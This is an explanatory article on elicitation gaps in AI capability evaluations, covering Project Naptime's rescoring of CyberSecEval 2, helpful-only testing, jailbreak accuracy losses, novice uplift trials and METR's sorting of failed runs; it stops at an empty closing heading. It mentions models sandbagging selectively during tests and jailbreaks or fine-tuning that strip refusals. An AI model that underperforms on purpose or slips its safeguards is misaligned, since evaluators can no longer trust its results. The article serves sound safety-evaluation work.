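# Elicitation gaps in AI capability evaluations: how far a tested model can be improved, and how much margin to leave

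## What an elicitation gap is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Developers, governments and independent groups run these tests before and after a model's release, especially for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the work of drawing out what the model can do through better instructions (the prompt), tools, larger budgets or some extra training. An elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test measured and the capability a specified actor could reach with the same model.

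### One test, two results

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests asked a model to exploit small, randomly generated programs with planted flaws. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the program copies its input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the length, and the model must supply an input that spills over and changes a neighbouring value. Changing the value earned 0.5, and setting it to what the program required earned 1.0. Most models scored 0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

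Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, ran the tests again. They thought the original set-up was unrealistically hard, because the model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single answer string, with no room to reason or try anything out. Without changing the models, they placed them inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, provided a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a reporting tool that triggered an automatic check of the solution. Each attempt could run for up to 16 steps.

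| Buffer overflow tests | Meta's paper | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The columns for 20 attempts report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Repetition alone explains little of GPT-4 Turbo's rise, since 20 attempts with the old prompt reached only 0.20, and every success earned half marks. The weaker models gained much less, partly because operating the tools takes some competence. A more trivial reason was that the prompt left out the fact that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence with that fact raised Gemini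 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The twentyfold improvement that made the case famous came from one kind of task, and the improvement was smaller on a second family of tests, on memory corruption. The best score in Meta's paper was 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime reached 0.76 with twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs had an unintended easy solution, and the score fell to 0.55 once they removed it. They had also added a memory-error detector to the test environment. With both changes, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt with the old prompt and 0.32 with Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 with the old prompt and 0.22 with Naptime. The scaffold's advantage on these tests came almost entirely from repeated attempts.

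Neither team claimed to have found the models' limits. Meta's team ran the models on default settings to demonstrate the benchmark. Glazunov and Brand wrote that their puzzles, which always contain a bug and a known way to reach it, leave out much of what a security researcher does. But by November 2024, a successor to their system, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database (Willison, 2024).

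### From a score to a decision

The tests in CyberSecEval 2 form a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluation meant to support a safety decision needs more than that. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas her group writes something closer to a protocol. The testers first improve their agent (the model together with its scaffold) on a development set of tasks by removing spurious failures, which are failed runs whose cause is easily fixed and is weak evidence about the model's capability. They then score the agent on a held-back test set.

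They may change the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write on one task, counted in word fragments called tokens. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data. Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anything that improves a model after its initial training, from a better prompt to a fine-tuning run, is called a post-training enhancement.

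Testers then compare the score with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds are usually stated in words, for instance that a model could carry out some class of attack without expert help, and nobody can test that directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual workaround, in which testers choose proxy tasks whose results give strong evidence about the threshold and set a pass condition below the threshold. The distance between the pass condition and the threshold is the safety margin. Some companies express it in months and others in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data.

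Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer judges a model to be at the threshold once it solves 60% of the proxy tasks, and sets its alarm at 40% to leave a margin. A model that scores 25% passes, and the developer releases it. If a better scaffold would have brought the same model to 65%, the developer has released a model above the threshold, even though its evaluation put the model well below it. The developer can't decide how large the margin should be until it knows what the margin has to cover.

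### Three parts of the gap

Write S for the measured score, T for what a competent tester could get from the same model today, A for what the specified actor could get today with a given budget, and F for what that actor could get later, once new techniques have appeared. Then

F − S = (T − S) + (A − T) + (F − A).

The first term is the shortfall of the test itself, which comes from bugs, clumsy prompts, missing tools, refusals and budgets that ran out. It is the part that testers can remove by working harder. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's rise on the buffer overflow tests belongs to this term, because well before Meta ran its tests, researchers had published on letting models reason at length and interact with running programs.

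The second term depends on who the actor is. Someone with specialist knowledge, private data, a large computing budget or a copy of the weights may get more out of the model than the testers did. Project Zero's staff were specialists who had been building their framework since mid-2023, so part of their gain probably belongs in this term. The term can also be negative, because a lone amateur may get less out of a model than a professional testing team. The next part of this section explains why that possibility matters.

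The third term covers techniques that nobody has published yet. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. Careful testing can't remove this term, so testers can only estimate it. The estimate matters most when a model can't be recalled, for example because its developer has published the weights.

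The sum is only a bookkeeping device, because scores have a ceiling and the parts interact. GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 after ten attempts, so better tools could not raise its score on those tasks any further. A new technique may also be worth more to an actor who can fine-tune. The split is useful because each part calls for different work: better testing for the first, a decision about whom to guard against for the second, and forecasting for the third.

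### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A successful run shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions. A failed run is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to bring it out. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability. A lower bound is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires some assurance that the people of concern could not get it past the threshold even with serious effort.

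A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only under certain conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.76 on memory corruption overstated the ability the tests were meant to measure, because they allowed an easy solution that Glazunov and Brand later removed. METR warns, in an overview of its testing resources, that testers who wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious will overestimate a model. A model that answers 60% of a question set correctly should do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but it may not do as well on real tasks, which aren't drawn from a question set.

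Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can't supply an upper bound on a model's capabilities. They hold that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability as well as possible, since more training, another scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn failure into success. They add that a model that barely fails at every component of a dangerous task looks safe, yet it might learn what it lacks from material placed in its prompt. In their view, more thorough testing of the present kind can't overcome this.

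Naptime, their leading example, supports them less than it first seems to, because it shows only that a test with poor elicitation can be wrong by a very wide margin. Anyone who read Meta's set-up could see that the model had no chance to reason or check its work. Still, failing to find a better method never proves that there is none. *Safety Cases* (2024), on structured arguments that an AI system is safe, accepts this even for GPT-2, a 2019 model that hardly anyone would call dangerous. It is hard to rule out that some later scaffold will make such a model dangerous, so an argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of harm must show a large margin.

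Barnett and Thiergart also make a weaker claim, which practical testing relies on. For misuse by people, testers need to know only what those people could extract from the model, not its full potential. Testers can put an upper bound on that if they are better at extracting capabilities than those people are. They may have advantages that outsiders lack, such as fine-tuning access or a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. In the terms used above, testers try to make the second part of the gap negative.

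These conditions are hard to meet. The testers' advantage largely disappears if thieves take the weights or the developer publishes them. Testers can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but it is much less clear whether they can outdo a state, partly because the relevant information is secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 under-elicited models or overlooked ways of causing harm. The weaker claim also covers only human actors. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found, or it might have underperformed on purpose during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

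I find no conflict between the two claims once the object of the bound is explicit.

The strong claim is about what the model can do at all, while the weaker one is about what a list of people with known means can get it to do over a period in which techniques don't change too much. A developer who writes "the model cannot do this" is making the strong claim with evidence for, at best, the weaker one.

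### Revealing a capability and teaching one

If testers fine-tune a model on examples of a task and its score rises, they may have revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. Prompts and scaffolds mostly avoid this ambiguity. The distinction matters for risk because an actor with few resources can unlock a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes data and effort.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of the difference. Before the model trains on each example, one records how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. The sum over all n examples is the description length, MDL. After training, one measures the finished model's average error on unseen examples, L, in the same unit. The excess description length is

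EDL = MDL − n × L,

which is roughly the amount of usable information that training moved from the data into the model.

In an invented example, two models train on 100 examples and both end with an error of 0.2 bits per example. The first starts at 2 bits and drops to 0.2 after three examples. Its MDL is 3 × 2 + 97 × 0.2 = 25.4 bits, and its EDL is 25.4 − 100 × 0.2 = 5.4 bits. The second improves slowly and averages 1.2 bits over the run, so its EDL is 120 − 20 = 100 bits. Their final errors are identical, but the first model needed only a hint about which of its abilities to use, while the second had to learn the task.

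Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count*, a paper on the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance, and that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information. Modern models have billions of weights, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests how much training can improve performance by changing only a small number of them. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

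A hidden ability is still hard to distinguish from an absent one. Donoway and colleagues point out that the two can produce the same score before any training. Early gains from training may also come from the model learning the expected answer format, and such gains don't show whether it has the ability being tested.

A deeper reason is that whether a capability is "already there" can only be defined relative to a budget. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly it can produce nearly anything. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines elicitation by what a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. What the model can practically produce depends on the sampling method, the signal used to pick out good answers and the compute available. Suppose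 a model solves a problem once in a thousand independent tries. A tester who allows ten tries has about a 1% chance of seeing a solution, and one who allows a thousand has about 63%. If fine-tuning then makes the solution routine, the first tester will think the model has learned something new and the second will not. Li and Liu also count tool use among the ways to expand what a model can reach, so part of Naptime's gain would count as capability creation, although the weights never changed.

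Related work on behaviour also shows that results depend on the set-up. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to claim falsely that it had run code, which an earlier search had found it doing, and to show two behaviours that the search had not found. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable parameters, the known behaviour reached 64% of its full-training level and the other two stayed at zero. The difference vanished when training could change all the parameters. The study tested tendencies rather than skills, so its result applies to capability tests only by analogy.

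For a safety decision, the resources needed to reach a capability matter more than whether it is labelled as elicited or taught. If the specified actor has thousands of worked examples and can pay for the training, an ability the actor would have to teach the model still belongs in the gap.

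## Deciding whose efforts the test must match

Testers have to decide what they want to claim before they choose tools or budgets. A usable claim has the form "an actor with this access, money, skill and time could not do X with this model", and each part of it changes the test. If the actor is one person with a biology degree, a few thousand dollars, six months and an ordinary paid account, the testers need good prompts, tools and a generous token budget, but they can skip any training run that person could not afford. If the actor is a state that has stolen the weights, few of those limits apply. The same low score could support a claim about the person but be almost no evidence for a claim about the state. A team that picks the actor after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one that its test already covers.

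### What each kind of access allows

Someone with only a chat window can improve the prompts, try again and copy answers by hand from one model to another. Someone with an API, which lets software call the model, can also build scaffolds, automate thousands of attempts and use programs to select the best answer. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with only this level of access. The provider still holds the model, so it can train the model to refuse, monitor use, restrict access to vetted customers and close accounts.

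Some providers also offer a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers can teach the model a task, and they may also remove its refusals. Providers usually screen the training data, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers got past the screening. It adds that Google at that time let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with no restriction on the data. If a product includes such an API, fine-tuning should count as one of the methods available to the actor.

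A thief who has the weights can fine-tune the model without anyone watching, and the developer can't cut off access. The thief is limited only by their own computing power, data and staff. Bowen and colleagues point out that some organisations keep a research version without safeguards, so the stolen copy may have none to remove.

Openly releasing a model's weights permanently gives everyone the same technical freedom. An unskilled actor can also download a fine-tuned version or a scaffold that a skilled one built and shared, so one actor's limited money and skill are much weaker support for the claim. Techniques that researchers publish years later will also work on the same weights.

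### Standing in for an adversary

Testers can't recruit real attackers, so they use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways to make this substitution.

In human-bounding elicitation, a red team (people who play the attacker) stands in for a person who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model to do harm. The claim about an actor's access, money, skill and time applies to this kind of elicitation. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that something in ordinary use will trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't, even if no user intends it. Here the testers need a stand-in for the model itself, such as a version trained to perform a dangerous task as well as it can. The claim becomes something like "no input that this model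 is likely to receive will lead it to do X". Testing with a strong red team doesn't establish that, because the model may have behaved differently for the red team than it will in use.

Human-bounding elicitation requires comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is larger than the likely combined pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The testers have an advantage in labour even over a short period, since 100 people working for two weeks put in about four years of work. But 100 contractors without the relevant training may still miss something that one specialist would try on the first day.

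The comparison also holds only at the time the testers make it. Better scaffolds and training methods keep appearing, and Redwood Research's essay concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". It suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repetition works against lone attackers because the red team reads the same published research as they do. It also depends on the weights staying on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, the developer can learn of a danger from a repeated test but can no longer withdraw the model.

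Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says testers should look for the score a model could likely reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out", whether through fine-tuning, prompting or more computation per task. Since elicitation has no natural end, one cautious rule would be to put in more effort than the attacker would, after adjusting for quality. The paper rejects this rule as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves the right amount as an open question.

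The paper's advice on testing safeguards suggests a partial answer. It gives the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for an attacker who may work much longer. Capability testers can likewise use access that the actor lacks to make up for having less time. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, goes further and proposes that companies test versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. Testers can't make up for less time this way if the actor has the model's weights, because the actor then has the same access.

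### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal counts as a failure in a capability test, so it can look like inability. But the actor may not face that refusal, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests that its safeguards should block. Testers can account for this by running a helpful-only model. Testers without one can assume that refusals will disappear and estimate the capability from questions the model doesn't refuse.

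A helpful-only model is a fair substitute only if it is at least as capable as the released model on subjects where neither refuses, a condition Bowen and colleagues include in their definition. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals, and they must then build one for the test. Removing refusals need not destroy knowledge. When Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 models fine-tuned to be helpful-only, the models refused far less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions.

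Labels don't reliably show whether the conversion worked. Meta described some models in a later round of its security tests as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions for its Claude 3 and 3.5 tests without stating how often they refused. Evaluators can show whether the conversion worked by reporting the number of refusals on the test itself.

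Helpful-only training may also fail to remove selective sandbagging, a limit that matters for generalization-bounding elicitation. The training will probably expose a general reluctance to cause harm and then remove it. But Redwood Research warns that sandbagging may be much more selective. A model that underperforms only on a few tasks of great strategic importance could pass through the training unchanged.

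Assuming that refusals will vanish may overstate the risk, because a jailbroken model sometimes gives worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied eight existing jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were still right. The jailbreak tax is

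JTax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Questions that the model still refuses don't enter J, so the tax leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting an answer.

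Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. These averages also overstate the loss for a competent attacker, who will not choose a jailbreak at random. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

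The losses were larger where the task needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the question set that relied most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied least. In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through an agentic task, one that takes many steps with tools, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The older argument may therefore still partly hold, because serious misuse often takes many steps. But this was only one experiment, and all the models came from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on a meaningful loss, and their data support this. A tester who assumes that refusals can be removed without any loss of capability will overstate what some attackers can do today, but the error is small for the attackers who matter most and has shrunk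 with each stronger generation of models.

### Results before and after mitigations

Testing the released version is still useful when a model has also been tested without safeguards. The test without safeguards estimates what an actor could do if the refusals and filters were gone, while the test with them shows how well they hold, but only against the attacks that testers tried. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both results, because each affects how the other should be interpreted.

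| | After mitigations, the model reliably refuses | After mitigations, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found before mitigations** | Release through an API or as open weights is probably safe | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found before mitigations** | A restricted API may be safe; the weights need protection and should stay closed | No release until the safeguards improve |

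They illustrated the scheme with four models from 2024. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. They then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% and 45%, and complied about as rarely as o1.

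If 60% is the highest acceptable capability, o1 and GPT-4o are both too capable for open release, and only o1 has safeguards that might justify offering it through an API. If the limit is 80%, all four models may be safe to release, but GPT-4o's record is still a reason to worry about its successor. The difference between the two OpenAI models would not have been visible from a capability score alone. Because the exercise used 39 requests and an arbitrary limit, it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't establish how safe any of these models was.

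A developer might object that it only needs to show either that the model can't do the dangerous thing or that its refusals hold. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations also help developers plan for later models and for safeguard failures. The second reason is stronger, because a developer can't rely on refusals once somebody steals the weights or publishes a good jailbreak, and only the result before mitigations indicates how bad that would be. A more practical objection is that a helpful-only model built for testing is itself worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues propose strict access controls, which reduce this danger but don't remove it.

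### The user's skill

A model gives help only when asked, so the user is part of the elicitation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published trial in a physical laboratory, shows how much this can matter. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers.

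Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). People with models tended to get further, though. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. In a pooled analysis added after seeing the results, the team estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

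The trial is weak evidence that the models were useless even to novices. The team had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is better evidence that novices don't get the full benefit of the abilities models show on biology benchmarks. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and someone new to the work can't easily spot these errors. Two people in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

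The trial can show very little about skilled users. It excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and it gave participants only four hours of training in using models. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, neither earlier experience with models nor heavier use clearly made a difference. But the odds ratio for heavier use ranged from 0.71 to 2.73, so a large benefit remains possible. Comparing novices with one another also reveals little about experts. Hong and colleagues say that the study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve and may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The models are also more than a year old.

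On tasks at a computer, novices gained much more but still left capability unused. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that access to models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The models often did better alone. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 0.253 and the best model alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. The second part of the gap defined in the previous section was therefore negative, because these users got less out of the models than a plain test did.

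Assisted novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 0.278 against the best model's 0.211. But some participants had found questions from that set online, so this exception is doubtful.

Skilled users may get more from a model partly because they check its answers. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 27,000 chat transcripts and found that fluent users took on harder tasks, questioned the answers and refined their requests. They met more failures than novices did, but they could see those failures and often partly recovered from them. They also succeeded more often on complex tasks. Novices more often ended a conversation satisfied with an inadequate answer. Because users weren't assigned to be fluent, the effect of skill with models can't be separated from that of general ability or subject knowledge.

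Few trials have tested experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts gained no significant benefit from standard and helpful-only versions of Claude 3. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about experts using a current one. A developer making a claim about trained biologists has to test trained biologists and give them time to learn where the model goes wrong.

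## Sorting failed runs into fixable and real ones

Once testers have decided whose efforts to match, they run the agent and have to explain the runs that failed. METR published guidelines for this in March 2024. Testers read each failed run, judge how easily someone could fix the cause, and correct the score for the failures that are easy to fix. The corrected score is meant to reflect what the model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without the testers having to do all of it.

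### From the development set to the test set

The testers begin by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. Its scaffold must at least let it reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the testers use the best one. A new model that handles tools or simple instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors needs more of this basic work before its failures are good evidence of what it can't do.

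The testers then run the agent on the development set, look for the most important causes of failure, and sort each into one of three classes.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on almost any task | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it on the development set, and correct for it whenever it appears on the test set |
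| Real | No obvious fix exists, and more elicitation may not help | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Try to fix it on the development set, but let test-set failures stand |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that its budget runs out; the browsing tool misreads a website that needs special handling | Either treat it as spurious throughout, or try to fix it on the development set and let test-set failures stand |

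Failures caused by refusals or by bugs in the agent, the task or the computers that run the test always count as spurious. Faults in the agent's behaviour are harder to classify. METR suggests calling such a fault spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that some training could change, whereas an agent that errs in both directions may just be bad at judging difficulty.

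When fixing one failure makes the opposite failure more likely, the correction can go too far. Some agents abandon a good approach too early on one task and stick with a hopeless one on the next. An instruction to persist would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

The testers fix what they can, run the development set again and repeat. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, the five most important ones.

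The testers then run the test set and identify every failure. If a failure is spurious, or of a type they had already decided to correct, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. They count all other failures as real and write a summary of each of those runs, so an outside reviewer can compare their explanation with the transcript, the full log of what the agent wrote, did and saw. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month, but warned that correcting failures at test time may take a lot of labour.

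### How well the classes hold up

METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method. It also had not tested experimentally whether the types of failure were "natural clusters" or behaved as expected, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

METR later applied the classes to GPT-4o. Trained annotators picked out the most consequential mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and it classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. The annotators also sorted the mistakes into 17 themes. The five most common accounted for about 74% of the failures, and bad reasoning alone accounted for 28%.

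METR then ran a small experiment to test whether an apparently easy fix would rescue a failed run. It chose ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. The team rewound each run to that point, sampled several alternative next actions, and continued with the first one that didn't repeat the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the agent repeated much the same action until its budget ran out.

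So at least some failures classed as spurious are fixable, but removing one obstacle often exposes another. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% interval for four successes is about 12% to 74%), and some of the four might have succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed.

Many fixable failures also limit what testers can conclude. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1-preview because many failures still looked fixable after the team had improved the scaffold.

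Whether a failure is spurious or real can depend on the choice of tasks. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) used Claude models to write code for evaluating other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 14 of 40 cases, and nine of those failures had a single cause: the code lacked a function that a testing library expects by default. Changing one setting by hand made all nine work, which would raise the success rate from 65% to 87.5%. If every task uses that library, one sentence in the prompt would prevent the problem, and the failure is spurious under METR's definition. But on a broad mix of programming tasks, the missing fact is one of thousands that a programmer might need, and METR lists a lack of task-specific facts among the real failures.

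The stopping rule has a similar weakness, because "the top five types of failure" depends on how narrowly testers define each type. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared two ways of sorting 961 failures from various combinations of models and scaffolds. Under eight fixed categories, the largest was incomplete work, with 264 failures. Sorting by specific error spread those 264 over 163 groups, and the largest group overall held 11 failures. The five largest groups could cover at most 55 failures, or under 6%, whereas the five broad types in the GPT-4o study covered 74%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because *ProbeAgent* searched for failures across many agents and METR studied one. Still, a team could satisfy the rule by fixing five narrow faults, or claim to have dealt with a broad type after fixing a small part of it.

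Careful reviewers also disagree about individual cases. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty because the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy, the instructions were ambiguous, or the database or grading contained errors. They scored agents by the probability of succeeding in all five of five attempts. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models had scored close to zero on the excluded half.

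An earlier check by a team at Amazon agreed with theirs on 41 of the 50 tasks. They also tried GPT-5 as an automatic judge. It caught 23 of the 25 tasks they considered faulty but also flagged 12 they considered sound. GPT-5 would have been useful as a first filter for human readers, but a tester who let it decide would have thrown out about a quarter of the benchmark by mistake.

Other evaluators have used the idea of a spurious failure without adopting METR's whole procedure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 runs on cybersecurity tasks, gives spurious failure as one possible definition of a quality problem in a transcript. The institute adds that its data don't show which problems would disappear with different prompts or another agent design.

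*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, applies a much narrower rule. It retries temporary connection errors a limited number of times and excludes runs spoiled by infrastructure failures from its main scores. Failures the agent caused still count, including invalid tool calls and exhausted budgets. Across its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received a score. The rule needs little judgement, so it suits comparisons between agents, but in a safety test it would leave many easily fixed failures in the score.

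### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent makes 40 runs on the test set and succeeds in 16. The testers classify 8 of the 24 failures as spurious, 4 as tradeoffs and 12 as real.

The score as run is 16/40, or 40%. Calculating it requires no judgement about why runs failed, so it is the easiest figure to reproduce and to compare with other agents tested in the same way. But it is a weak basis for a safety claim, because the testers already know that eight runs failed for reasons they could easily remove.

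Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 24/40, or 60%. METR's guidelines allow this, and it avoids the need for new runs. It is also cautious, because it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong in those eight runs. But six of ten repaired runs in the GPT-4o experiment still failed, which suggests that 60% is probably too high an estimate.

Suppose the testers repair the faults and run those eight tasks again, and five succeed. The score becomes 21/40, or 52.5%. This is the best estimate of what the repaired agent can do, because it uses measured results for the eight tasks instead of an assumption. But with only eight reruns, a 95% interval for their success rate is wide, from about 24% to 91%. That would put the overall score between 45% and 58% even if the other 32 results were exact.

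Repeating only the failures can also bias the score upwards. An agent that submits unchecked answers will sometimes be right by luck, and those successes still count while the unlucky runs get a second chance. Running all 40 tasks again with the repaired agent removes the bias but takes five times as many runs.

Adding the tradeoffs gives 28/40, or 70%. This figure makes sense for an actor with a narrow goal, who can tailor the scaffold to one kind of task and doesn't care if it gets worse at others. A single agent that must handle the whole test set may not reach 70%, because the fixes can conflict.

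If the developer had set its alarm at 55%, the model would pass with a score of 40% or 52.5% and set off the alarm with 60% or 70%. Testers should therefore choose the scoring rule before they see the results, and publish the four counts so that others can recalculate the score. METR adds that choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. If the score falls significantly after such choices, that is evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

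### Successes that overstate the model

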